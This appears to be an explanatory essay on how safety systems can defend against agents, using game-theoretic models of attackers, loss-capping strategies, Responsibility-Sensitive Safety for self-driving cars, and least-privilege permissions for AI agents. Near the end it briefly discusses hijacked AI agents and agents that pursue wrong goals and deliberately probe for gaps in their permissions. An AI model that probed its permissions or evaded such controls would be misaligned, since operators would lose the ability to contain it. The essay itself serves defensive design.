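When a player chooses between two actions, the probability of choosing each depends only on λ and the difference between their expected payoffs. If one is better by 5, a player with λ = 0.2 chooses it 73% of the time, and a player with λ = 2 almost always does. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) notes that minor errors are more likely than costly ones. This property is attractive for a safety system, which doesn't have to assume that an attacker is as likely to miss a huge advantage as a trivial one.

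Suppose the gatekeeper's attacker knows c and weighs the two expected damages in this way. It attacks payments with probability

a = exp(10λ(1 − c)) / [exp(10λ(1 − c)) + exp(4λc)],

and the gatekeeper minimises 10a(1 − c) + 4(1 − a)c. At λ = 0.1, the best choice is c = 1. The attacker then expects damage of 0 from payments and 4 from the logs, but it attacks the logs only 60% of the time, so the expected loss is about 2.40. At λ = 0.5, the attacker is sharper, and the gatekeeper does best with c ≈ 0.78.

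| Attacker the gatekeeper plans for | c | Expected loss if right | Worst loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (λ = 0) | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| λ = 0.1 | 1 | 2.40 | 4.00 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.78 | 2.76 | 3.12 |
| Perfect (maximin) | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Planning for a weaker attacker offers larger gains but carries larger risks. Planning for λ = 0.5 saves about 0.1 compared with maximin and risks 0.26, while planning for λ = 0.1 saves 0.46 and risks 1.14.

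The gatekeeper can estimate λ from past attacks. If it held c at 0.5, the expected damages were 5 and 2, so the model predicts that a = 1 / (1 + exp(−3λ)). If 70 of 100 attacks were on payments, the most likely value of λ is the one that makes a equal 0.7, which is about 0.28. Seven of ten attacks would give the same estimate, but an attacker who chose targets by coin toss could easily produce that result too.

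An estimate of λ from one setting can't simply be reused in another. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) points out that λ is in units of inverse utility, so its value changes with the scale of the payoffs. If someone recorded the gatekeeper's losses as 100 and 40 instead of 10 and 4, the same attacker would have a λ of 0.028 instead of 0.28. An operator who kept using 0.28 with the new numbers would be assuming a far more precise attacker.

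### When both sides make errors

In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses according to the formula above and has correct beliefs about the others. The payoffs uᵢⱼ depend on the probabilities that the formula produces, so a solution is a set of probabilities that the formula returns unchanged. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. If both players in the two-server game have λ = 0.5, the gatekeeper inspects payments about 75% of the time and the attacker targets payments about 44% of the time, compared with 71% and 29% in the Nash equilibrium.

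This equilibrium predicts how two error-prone players will behave. A safety system that can calculate its best choice exactly has no reason to add errors to that choice, so the earlier calculation, in which only the attacker errs, is a better guide for it. The equilibrium is more useful to a system that watches two other agents interact.

Fitting the equilibrium takes more work, because the program has to solve the game again for different values of λ. A common shortcut uses the observed frequencies of play as each side's beliefs and fits λ to the resulting payoffs. Bland and Turocy show that this shortcut gives systematically different results. In games where players randomise, such as the gatekeeper's, those results can misrepresent how well the equilibrium fits. The gatekeeper's own estimate avoids this problem because the gatekeeper knows c and needs to explain only the attacker's response.

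A more basic objection comes from Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), who proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that, without further assumptions about the errors, the model can account for any pattern of behaviour in any game of this type. Goeree and colleagues reply that the proof depends on errors that are correlated or that follow different distributions for different actions. The logit formula rests on the usual assumption that errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, a player must choose the better of two options at least half the time, and data can contradict that prediction.

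The reply works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, but it is less reassuring when nobody has confirmed what an AI agent wants. If an attacker valued the logs highly for the evidence they hold, the gatekeeper would mistake it for a careless attacker of payments. The gatekeeper would then fit a low λ and guard the log server less, even though that server was the attacker's target.

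### Combining levels and errors

Evans and Prokopenko explain that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models assume players best-respond but not that their beliefs about each other are correct, while quantal response equilibrium assumes correct beliefs but not best responses. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) shows that the two families overlap, because the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a quantal response model in which players underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. Its experiments found evidence that players' errors depend on payoffs and, only in some games, that players underestimate others in this way.

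The quantal cognitive hierarchy drops both assumptions. D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, attribute this model to work by James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown published in 2017. Let D(k) be the share of players at level k, and let s̄₋ᵢ(k) be the average behaviour of the other player's levels below k, weighted by those shares. At level k, player i chooses action a with probability

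sᵢ(k)(a) = exp(λuᵢ(a, s̄₋ᵢ(k))) / (sum of exp(λuᵢ(b, s̄₋ᵢ(k))) over all of player i's actions b).

The overall prediction for player i is the average over all levels,

D(0)sᵢ(0) + D(1)sᵢ(1) + D(2)sᵢ(2) + …

With λ = 0.5, for example, a level-1 attacker attacks payments 82% of the time if it expects the gatekeeper to choose at random, whereas one that makes no errors always attacks them. To use the model, someone must estimate λ and the shares D(k) and specify what level 0 does.

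### The problem of level 0

Every other level responds to level 0, directly or through the levels between, so a mistake about level 0 affects the whole prediction even if hardly any real player is at that level. The traditional assumption that level-0 players choose at random is only a convenient one. D'Eon and colleagues report that Wright and Leyton-Brown improved predictions substantially by replacing it with simple rules of thumb that people might follow. A level-0 player might choose the action with the highest possible payoff or the one with the highest worst-case payoff, or might look for the outcome that is fairest or gives both players the highest total.

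The second rule is a crude form of worst-case planning, and it reverses the advice in the two-server game. A level-0 gatekeeper that follows it always inspects payments, because it can then lose at most 4. A level-1 attacker expects this and attacks the logs, so a level-2 gatekeeper inspects the logs. If level 0 were random, the level-2 gatekeeper would inspect payments instead. So if the safety system assumes that level 0 follows the rule but the attacker expects random inspection, the system inspects the logs while the attacker targets payments. The system then loses 10, the worst possible result, even though it judged the attacker's depth of reasoning correctly.

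Data can sometimes help researchers choose between starting points. Nagel considered whether people reason from 50 or from 100, the highest number allowed. When p was 4/3, reasoning from 100 would have led to 100 at every step, but people's choices clustered around several numbers, which a starting point of 50 explained better.

GameNet, an earlier neural network, learned level 0 from data and predicted human choices very well. D'Eon and colleagues proved that its supposed level-0 part was flexible enough to reason strategically by itself, so the number of levels in such a model does not measure how deeply anyone reasons. They built ElementaryNet, whose level 0 cannot reason strategically, and compared the two networks on records of human play. Without higher levels, ElementaryNet predicted much worse than GameNet, which suggests that people do reason about one another. With higher levels,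 the two were statistically indistinguishable, even when level 0 could use only the rules of thumb from Wright and Leyton-Brown's work.

For human players, then, a fairly simple level 0 is good enough. An AI agent may start from something else, such as whatever its training or instructions make most natural, and a safety system would have to identify that starting point before relying on the levels above it.

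### Defences built on a model of the attacker

A defender may not know which kind of error an attacker makes. Żychowski and Mańdziuk note that researchers have proposed several models of human bias for security games but have not agreed on which is most accurate. Their method therefore trains a neural network on past attacks to estimate how well a defence will do, without using the attacker's payoffs or type of bias. A search program then looks for the defence with the highest estimate. In 90 simulated network-inspection games, the method had an advantage over existing ones when the attacker was not perfectly rational.

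However, the training set for each game had 5,000 examples from simulated attackers with the same kind of bias that the defence later faced. A safety system would rarely have so many recorded attacks by one agent, and could not be sure that the next attack would follow the same pattern.

Sanjab and Saad defined their levels by hand for a small model of an electricity grid with six transmission lines. In this zero-sum game, an attacker feeds false data to the control system to make it disconnect one line, and the defender can secure the data for one line. A level-0 attacker picks a line at random. A level-1 attacker sees how much power each line carries and attacks line 1, which carries the most. A level-2 attacker knows the whole system and attacks line 3, whose loss costs the operator most.

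These levels measure knowledge of the grid, so they differ from the levels in the guessing game. All three attackers assume that the defender chooses at random. The defender doesn't know which type it faces, only that each level is τ times as common as the one below. (This τ is a ratio between neighbouring levels, whereas in the cognitive hierarchy it is an average number of steps.)

At τ = 0.5, where weak attackers are most common, the defender does best by always securing line 1. Sanjab and Saad report that this improves its expected result by 78% over the equilibrium defence. They report gains of 67% at τ = 1 and 55% at τ = 5, and conclude that modelling the attacker helps less as the attacker becomes more capable.

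The payoffs printed in the same paper do not support these figures. Based on those payoffs, the expected cost at τ = 0.5 is about $94,300 with the fitted defence and $110,200 with the equilibrium defence, a saving of about 14%. The same calculation gives a saving of about 13% at τ = 1 and 48% at τ = 5, so the saving is largest when capable attackers are most common. This is because a level-2 attacker knows the grid perfectly but does not consider the defender, so it always attacks line 3. A defender who expects this can secure that line every time.

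Both sets of figures come from a calculation, not from tests with human or automated attackers. The results hold only for attackers who never learn what the defender is doing. An attacker who discovered that the defender always secured line 1 could attack line 3 and cost the operator about $142,300, some $32,000 more than under the equilibrium defence.

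## The case for using a model while capping the loss if it is wrong

The maximin gatekeeper inspects payments five times in seven, while a gatekeeper that relies on the random-attacker model inspects payments every time. Many strategies lie between these two, so supporters of a compromise treat caution as a matter of degree. The operator decides how much loss to accept if the model is wrong, and the safety system relies on the model as far as that limit allows.

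### Limiting the loss

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, asked what happens when a program that models its opponents meets one it cannot model, such as an opponent that is modelling the program in return. Their solution was to rule out strategies that could go too badly wrong. A strategy sᵢ is ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the security level vᵢ:

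uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ − ε for every s₋ᵢ.

A strategy's exploitability is the gap between the guaranteed value and the strategy's worst expected payoff. An ε-safe strategy has an exploitability of at most ε, so if ε is 0, only maximin strategies qualify. The player picks the ε-safe strategy that does best against its model of the opponent, which is called an ε-safe best response.

In the two-server game the guaranteed loss is 20/7, and a gatekeeper with c above 5/7 can lose at most 4c. It is therefore ε-safe as long as c ≤ 5/7 + ε/4. Its expected loss against a random attacker is 5 − 3c, so it should go right up to that limit, where it expects to lose

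20/7 − 0.75ε.

Each unit of extra risk reduces expected loss by 0.75 units, until ε reaches about 1.14 and c reaches 1. With ε = 0.5, the gatekeeper inspects payments 84% of the time. Its expected loss is 2.48 if the model is right and at most 3.36 if it is wrong.

### Giving the model a chance of being wrong

Some operators will find it easier to say how likely the model is to be wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, imagine a player who knows an old version of an opposing program and suspects that its designer has since changed part of it. In their restricted Nash response, the opponent follows the model with probability 1 − q and plays freely with probability q, and the player uses its equilibrium strategy for this modified game. Because the game is zero-sum, an opponent that plays freely does its worst. The gatekeeper therefore minimises

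(1 − q) × (loss if the model is right) + q × (worst loss).

With the random-attacker model and c at or above 5/7, this is

(1 − q)(5 − 3c) + q × 4c = 5(1 − q) + (7q − 3)c.

If q is below 3/7, the total falls as c rises, so the gatekeeper should set c = 1. If q is above 3/7, the total rises with c, so the gatekeeper should return to the maximin value of 5/7. Going below 5/7 never helps, because both parts of the loss then increase. At q = 0.2, always inspecting payments gives a total of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, compared with 2.86 for maximin. Even if the gatekeeper thinks the model has a 40% chance of being wrong, it still does best by relying on the model completely.

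Setting ε and setting q lead to the same family of strategies. Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted response is an ε-safe best response for some ε, namely its own exploitability. A strategy that was no more exploitable but did better against the model would also do better in the modified game, since it would gain when the opponent follows the model and lose no more when the opponent plays freely. But the restricted response is already the best choice in that game, so no such strategy exists.

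The reverse follows from the shape of the trade-off. Plot the most a player can gain against the model for each level of exploitability. The curve never gets steeper as exploitability grows, because a player can always randomise between two strategies on it. A restricted response sits where

slope of the curve = q / (1 − q),

or at a corner where the slope passes through that value. In the two-server game the curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.75, which equals q/(1 − q) only when q = 3/7. All the values of c from 5/7 to 1 tie at that point, and no other q leads to the ones in between. An operator who wants c = 0.84 has to ask for it by setting ε.

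The line is straight and the switch is abrupt because a random attacker splits its attacks evenly whatever the gatekeeper does. A quantal attacker that knows c moves towards the logs as the gatekeeper moves towards payments, so each further step saves less and the curve bends.

| Model-error probability q | Best c, random-attacker model | Best c, quantal model with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.78 |
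| 0.2 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both models give the maximin strategy at q = 3/7. When c = 5/7, the two attacks have equal expected damage, so the quantal attacker also picks a server at random, and the first small step away from maximin has the same value under either model.

### The trade-off in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested restricted responses in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They built counter-strategies to seven poker programs, choosing q each time so that the exploitability was about 100, measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750. The table shows four of the seven programs, but the averages cover all seven and a near-equilibrium one.

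| Target program | Best response: win against target | Best response: average | Restricted response: win against target | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The near-equilibrium program won only 93 from A60, the weakest opponent, but it lost to none of the seven and averaged 56. Restricted responses won much more from their targets, and they did not lose heavily to the other opponents, as most of the best responses did. When Johanson and colleagues varied q, the curve of gain against exploitability rose steeply and then flattened. A player could therefore become far less exploitable by giving up a small part of its gain.

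Restricted responses also performed better when the model was slightly outdated. S1239 and S1399 came from the same training method, run for different lengths of time. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239 itself. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239. But each restricted response is still tailored to one opponent, and three of the seven averaged less than the near-equilibrium program.

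Those models typically came from five million observed hands. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that with fewer than 100,000, relying more on the model made a restricted response both more exploitable and less profitable. A single q treats the model as equally reliable everywhere, although the data may cover some situations thousands of times and others never. They gave each decision point its own weight instead. In one version,

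weight on the model = maximum weight × n / (n + s),

where n is the number of times the program has seen the opponent act at that point, and s controls how slowly trust grows. With s = 1, nine observations give 90% of the maximum weight. With no observations the weight is zero, and the program assumes the worst. Under a similar rule, in which trust grew in a straight line up to ten observations, 100 or 1,000 observed games brought only a tiny gain but added little risk unless the maximum weight was 1. A safety system that used such a rule would give an agent no credit, in an emergency, for a thousand routine tasks done well.

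### Safe equilibrium

Ganzfried drops both the fitted model and the zero-sum assumption. In a safe equilibrium, the counterpart minimizes the safety system's payoff with probability q and otherwise plays a best response based on its own payoffs. The safety system plays a best response to this mixture. Setting q = 0 gives a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's full definition also allows the counterpart to assign some probability to the safety system minimizing the counterpart's payoff.

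Ganzfried proved that every finite game has a safe equilibrium for every value of q. For two players, the proof splits each player into one who pursues its own payoff and one who tries to harm the opponent, then applies Nash's theorem to the resulting four-player game. Finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard when q is below 1, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took 3.8 seconds on average for two players with 25 actions each, but nearly eight minutes for three players with five actions each.

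In Chicken, a driver does equally well by swerving or going straight if the other driver goes straight 10% of the time. Suppose the other driver is hostile with probability q, always goes straight when hostile, and is otherwise rational. If q is below 0.1, a rational opponent can go straight just often enough to bring the overall probability of going straight to 10%, and swerving 90% of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, remains a safe-equilibrium strategy. If q is above 0.1, that probability exceeds 10% even if a rational opponent always swerves, so the first driver should always swerve, which is the maximin strategy.

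In Ganzfried's other example, a defender has three targets, and the result is a third strategy between the two extremes. The worst expected payoffs in the table follow from the payoffs Ganzfried gives.

| q | Chance of defending targets 1, 2 and 3 | Worst expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.314 (Nash) | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| 0.569 to 1 (maximin) | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 |

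In this example, the defender expects −0.96 in all three cases if the attacker behaves exactly as the equilibrium assumes. The maximin strategy guarantees that amount against any attacker, so the defender takes on more risk at low values of q without improving its expected payoff. Before accepting extra risk, an operator should check how much it would improve the expected payoff.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

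A player who meets the same opponent repeatedly can finance its risks from the opponent's mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, developed this approach after conjecturing in earlier work that no player could exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that it depends on gifts, which are opponent strategies that fail to do the most damage possible against some equilibrium strategy. The player keeps a running balance, starting at zero:

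new balance = old balance + expected payoff against the observed action − value of the game.

The expected payoff averages over the player's own random choices, so a lucky guess does not count as a gift. If part of the opponent's behaviour is hidden, the player assumes the most harmful behaviour that fits what it saw. It may then use a strategy whose exploitability is no greater than the balance.

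Suppose the gatekeeper's network also has a test server, where an undetected attack causes a loss of 1. The maximin strategy still leaves that server uninspected, because an attack there causes a loss of less than 2.86. If the attacker strikes it anyway, the balance rises by 1.86. The gatekeeper can then inspect payments alone for a round, because that strategy's exploitability of 1.14 is below the balance. If the attacker then attacks the logs, the gatekeeper loses 4 and its balance falls to 0.71, so it has to become more cautious again. Its total loss over the two rounds is 5, less than the 5.71 that maximin allows for.

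In the original game with two servers, however, the gatekeeper never receives a gift. At c = 5/7 it loses 2.86 to either attack, so the attacker cannot make a mistake. A gatekeeper that risks only its winnings must therefore play maximin forever, even against an attacker who chooses each attack by tossing a coin.

McCracken and Bowling's earlier method avoids this by adding a small allowance to the balance each round. The allowance shrinks over time, so the average loss per round is no worse than maximin's in the long run, but the total extra loss can keep growing. In tests on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors tournament, the method significantly improved the scores of 15 and did not significantly lower any.

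Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger guarantee in *Best of Both Worlds*. Their algorithm at first plays a chosen safe strategy almost all the time and gives a small weight to a program that learns from results. Each time the safe strategy looks clearly worse than an alternative, the algorithm doubles that weight and restarts the learning program. If losses range from 0 to 1 per round, its total expected loss is at most 1 more than that of the safe strategy, however many rounds it plans for. Its average result also approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The safe strategy must use every action with some minimum probability, as the gatekeeper's does. Since the gatekeeper's largest loss is 10, the algorithm's total expected loss would be at most 10 more than the safe strategy's, which equals the loss from one undetected attack on payments. Against a coin-tossing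 attacker, its average loss would gradually fall towards 2.

This trade-off is worthwhile if the operator can survive the largest possible loss in a round. A guarantee of at most one extra attack helps little if a single successful attack would be a disaster.

### Increasing reliance as evidence accumulates

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines restricted responses with a limit on how much the program could lose to a perfect opponent. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and records how often the opponent takes each action in each type of situation. At set points in the match, it calculates a range of plausible values for each frequency. If the whole range lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, the program adds the deviation to its model, using the end of the range closest to equilibrium. It then calculates a restricted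 response to this cautious model, raising the model's weight by at most two steps at a time on a scale from 0 to 0.9. Before using a new strategy, the program calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win from it and rejects the strategy if the amount is over the limit.

The main test used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. The program played 800-hand matches against 24 opponents, repeating each match ten times, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand. Half of the opponents made one or two serious errors, and the rest made small errors in many situations. Gains are averages over the last fifth of the hands.

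| Method | Gain per hand over equilibrium | Highest exploitability of any strategy used |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium until profit is confirmed, then full best response | 0.034 | not limited |
| Restricted response with the model's weight fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

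Li and Huang emphasise that their method gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule in the first row. But a restricted response with a fixed weight gained almost as much as theirs, so hedging produced most of the improvement and the schedule added little. Their method's main advantage is that it enforces the limit on exploitability. On a smaller set of opponents, a fixed weight of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248, well over the limit of 0.15. The coin toss used the same model, yet its exploitability was more than 13 times the limit because it played an unhedged best response half of the time.

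The limit also held against opponents designed to abuse the method. One opponent made deliberate errors until the program relied on its model, then switched to the most damaging reply. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand with the limit and 1.25 without it. Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands of this kind in Leduc hold'em, a larger version of it, and Liar's Dice, and found no violations. The limit works even if the program never notices that its model has failed, because the program calculates the worst case without using the model.

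The method learns slowly. Among the 12 opponents with many small errors, it found something to exploit in one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Errors in rare situations are even harder to exploit. In the larger version of Leduc, three opponents made errors worth at least 1.30 chips per hand in a situation that seldom arose, and the program gained nothing from those errors in 800 hands. A safety system could learn faster by deliberately testing the other agent, but tests are also risky. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) therefore applies the loss limit to every strategy the player uses, including those it uses only to gather information.

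The exact check requires a game small enough to search completely, such as Leduc, which has 288 distinct decision points and takes about three milliseconds to check. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) extended restricted responses to much larger games by looking only a limited number of moves ahead. For a group of language-model agents, an automated search like MaMa's can show that a strategy breaks the loss limit but cannot prove that it never will.

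### Outside two-player zero-sum games

Critics can object that these guarantees are clearest in two-player zero-sum games, which are rare in practice. In such games a capable opponent will hold the player to its security level, so ε is a meaningful measure of what the player gives up. In a mixed-motive game the security level may be far below what two sensible agents would achieve together, and insisting on a guarantee close to that level can prevent cooperation.

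In the example of two people sharing a network, running the defective software guarantees a wait of at most 3 milliseconds. A person who runs the correct version with probability r could wait up to 3 + r milliseconds on average, so capping the possible loss at ε means r can be at most ε. Suppose a safety system expects the other side to copy its policy. Its best choice would be to run the correct version all the time and wait 1 millisecond. With ε = 0.5 it can do so only half the time, and if the other side independently does the same, both wait 2 milliseconds on average. The cap therefore doubles the delay to protect against a possible loss of one more millisecond.

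One reply is that the methods can be adapted. Ganzfried's safe equilibrium covers games with several players and mixed motives, and can include a fitted model of each opponent. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* covers two-player games that need not be zero-sum, and lets the player set its confidence in the prediction separately from the risk it will tolerate. The operator of the shared network could then keep high confidence in cooperation and decide separately whether an extra millisecond is acceptable. Müller and colleagues' result also holds beyond two-player zero-sum games, because it compares the player's performance with that of a safe strategy the player chooses, and requires no assumption about the other players' goals.

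That last idea also helps when nobody can calculate an equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini measure gifts relative to the worst case of the player's existing strategy, and suggest extending this to games with more than two players. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* likewise argues that the usual standard of safety is too strict, since a player's starting strategy is often exploitable itself. A safety system could then be guaranteed to do no worse than the policy it replaces, though the usefulness of that guarantee depends on the old policy.

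These replies preserve a limit on the safety system's own losses but do not settle its size, since a sensible ε or q depends on the stakes. A limit also cannot improve on the security level. If no inspection could protect the backup server, every strategy would be ε-safe even with ε = 0, so the limit would not rule out any of them.

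## The case for limiting what other agents can do

A cap on losses could not help with a backup server that no inspection could protect. If the operator instead removes the counterpart's access to that server, the attacker can reach only the payments and log servers, and the maximin gatekeeper's worst expected loss falls from 20 to 2.86.

The operator can reduce losses further without learning anything about the attacker. If a transfer limit reduces the loss from an attack on payments from 10 to 4, the maximin gatekeeper inspects each server half the time and has an expected loss of 2. A gatekeeper that relies on a wrong forecast, and inspects the logs while the attacker targets payments, loses 4 instead of 10.

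Besides restricting agents, an operator using this approach can establish who is responsible for each one, agree on shared rules with other operators, and attach consequences to breaking them. Restrictions can also make other guarantees usable. For instance, preventing an agent from taking harmful actions would help satisfy the no-sabotage assumption behind Carroll's result on linear pay.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

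A self-driving car cannot restrict how other drivers brake, so it has to rely on shared rules. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

A car surrounded by other cars cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it cannot avoid being surrounded unless it stays parked. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. Planning for the extreme worst case would make driving impossible, much as overcautious robots can freeze in a crowd.

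The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Let vᵣ and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and let ρ be the rear car's reaction time. RSS assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a while reacting and then brakes by at least b_min, and that the front car brakes by at most b_max. The smallest safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

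Take two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², a minimum braking rate of 5 m/s² for the rear car and a maximum of 8 m/s² for the front car. The gap is

15 + 0.375 + 99.225 − 56.25 ≈ 58 metres.

If the front car might stop instantly, the last term disappears and the gap grows to about 115 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,700 cars an hour at the shorter gap and 900 at the longer one.

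When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within its reaction time and then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car stays within its braking limit and does not reverse. The proof is by induction. The car starts in a safe position, and each time the gap becomes too small, the required response prevents a collision until the position is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the result for cars driving one behind the other.

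A proof has a practical advantage over testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show by testing alone that it causes at most one fatality per billion hours. Any change to the planning software would restart the count. However, the proof covers only the car's decisions, so a car that misjudges the distance ahead can still crash.

The proof also fails if the front car brakes harder than the limit of 8 m/s². If it braked at 10 m/s², the safe gap would be about 70 metres, so a rear car 58 metres behind could hit it. But the rear car would still stop in time if it held its speed while reacting and then braked at 5.2 m/s². So cautious assumptions about one's own car can make up for some errors in the assumptions about the other car.

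### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, since the rear car cannot determine how well the front car brakes. A technical standard from IEEE (2022), an international association of engineers, now covers part of this. IEEE 2846 defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers of automated driving systems must consider. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates this with the question of whether a planner should allow for someone suddenly jumping into the road. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Intel offered RSS as a starting point for the standard, and an Intel engineer led the working group.

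*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard covers only basic assumptions about motion and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. They can do this using data from real traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived numerical limits for four driving scenarios, taking into account how often road users behaved in each way. Such limits are themselves a kind of forecast, and they can leave out behaviour that is possible but rare.

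The standard also doesn't ensure that vehicles which follow it are safe together, as Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*. They show that agents can each be safe with the same reference agent but unsafe with one another. Suppose cars drive at 30 m/s, 35 metres apart, and take 0.5 s to react. The reference car brakes at 6 m/s². A car that brakes at 8 m/s² and a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can each drive safely in front of the reference car or behind it. But if the weaker braker follows the stronger one, it needs a gap of almost 49 metres, so it crashes when both brake.

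Li and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated warehouse with 256 possible robot designs, which differed only in where they looked for other robots before moving. Thirty-eight designs worked well alongside copies of themselves, but the largest set that worked in every combination had five, partly because robots that yield to the left collide with robots that yield to the right.

The proposed solution is a stricter test. In the driving example, a new car would generally have to brake no harder than the hardest-braking reference car and stop within the longest stopping distance among the reference cars, so both the stronger and the weaker braker would fail. Developers could then test their agents separately, without revealing their designs, and still know that any agents that passed would be safe together. But someone has to choose the reference agents, and Li and colleagues have no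 general method for doing this well.

### When someone breaks the rule

RSS holds a road user responsible for an accident if it failed to respond as the rules require. A front car that brakes harder than the limit would be at fault even though the rear car hit it. This gives the front car's maker a reason to respect the limit, but it doesn't protect the people in the rear car.

When one car breaks a rule, RSS therefore also requires the other car to avoid the accident if it can do so without causing another one. The second car assumes the offender will carry on as it is, with the same acceleration until it stops. It then looks for a manoeuvre that prevents the collision and restores a safe distance, while still obeying the rules towards everyone else. So RSS returns to prediction at this point, though only a very simple kind. The manoeuvre could fail if the offender changed course again,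 and sometimes no safe manoeuvre exists.

Responsibility deters people only if someone can identify the offender and impose a penalty. Number plates identify drivers, and insurers and courts can penalise them. So far, few AI agents have a reputation to lose, and none answer to a court.

### Permissions and identity for AI agents

An operator often has more control over a software agent than a driver has over other cars, because the operator can make some actions impossible. One way to do this is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current task and requiring explicit approval for more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) finds, in a companion report on AI agents, that least privilege is one of the clearest areas of agreement among governments and developers.

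The companion report recommends that developers grant permissions for the task at hand instead of giving an agent lasting rights, and that they rule out some actions entirely. Operators should also run agents in isolated environments. In work on its coding agent, which the report cites, Anthropic argues that this isolation must cover both files and network connections, because a hijacked agent with access to only one could otherwise use it to reach the other.

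Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, and identity helps people find out who is answerable for it. Casper and Mindermann recommend that each agent carry credentials that expire and can't be passed on. These should show who authorised the agent and for what, so others can check who they are dealing with, trace actions afterwards and intervene if something goes wrong. This is difficult in systems that create, copy and delete agents too fast for permanent credentials to be practical.

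The companion report suggests limiting how many agents can run at once and how far they can pass tasks on to others. It also recommends human approval for actions that are risky or hard to reverse. But people who see too many requests begin to approve them without looking, and an attacker could flood them with requests to exploit this. Several of the report's sources therefore favour asking less often and relaxing the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Relaxing requirements brings back some dependence on prediction, because an agent's good record may not continue.

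The companion report's measures are for agents that are hijacked, misused or malfunctioning, not for agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. Least privilege would restrict those agents too, but an agent that deliberately looks for gaps in its permissions is harder to restrict than one that makes mistakes. The report also notes that insurance and liability for agents are at an early stage, so the consequences that RSS relies on are largely missing.

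### Agents from unknown operators

An organisation can set the permissions of its own agents, but it controls an outside agent only where that agent uses the organisation's systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines this problem and lists controls that organisations can use, but makes no policy recommendations. Its hardest case is an open environment, such as the public internet, where agents from unknown operators meet without any common authority.

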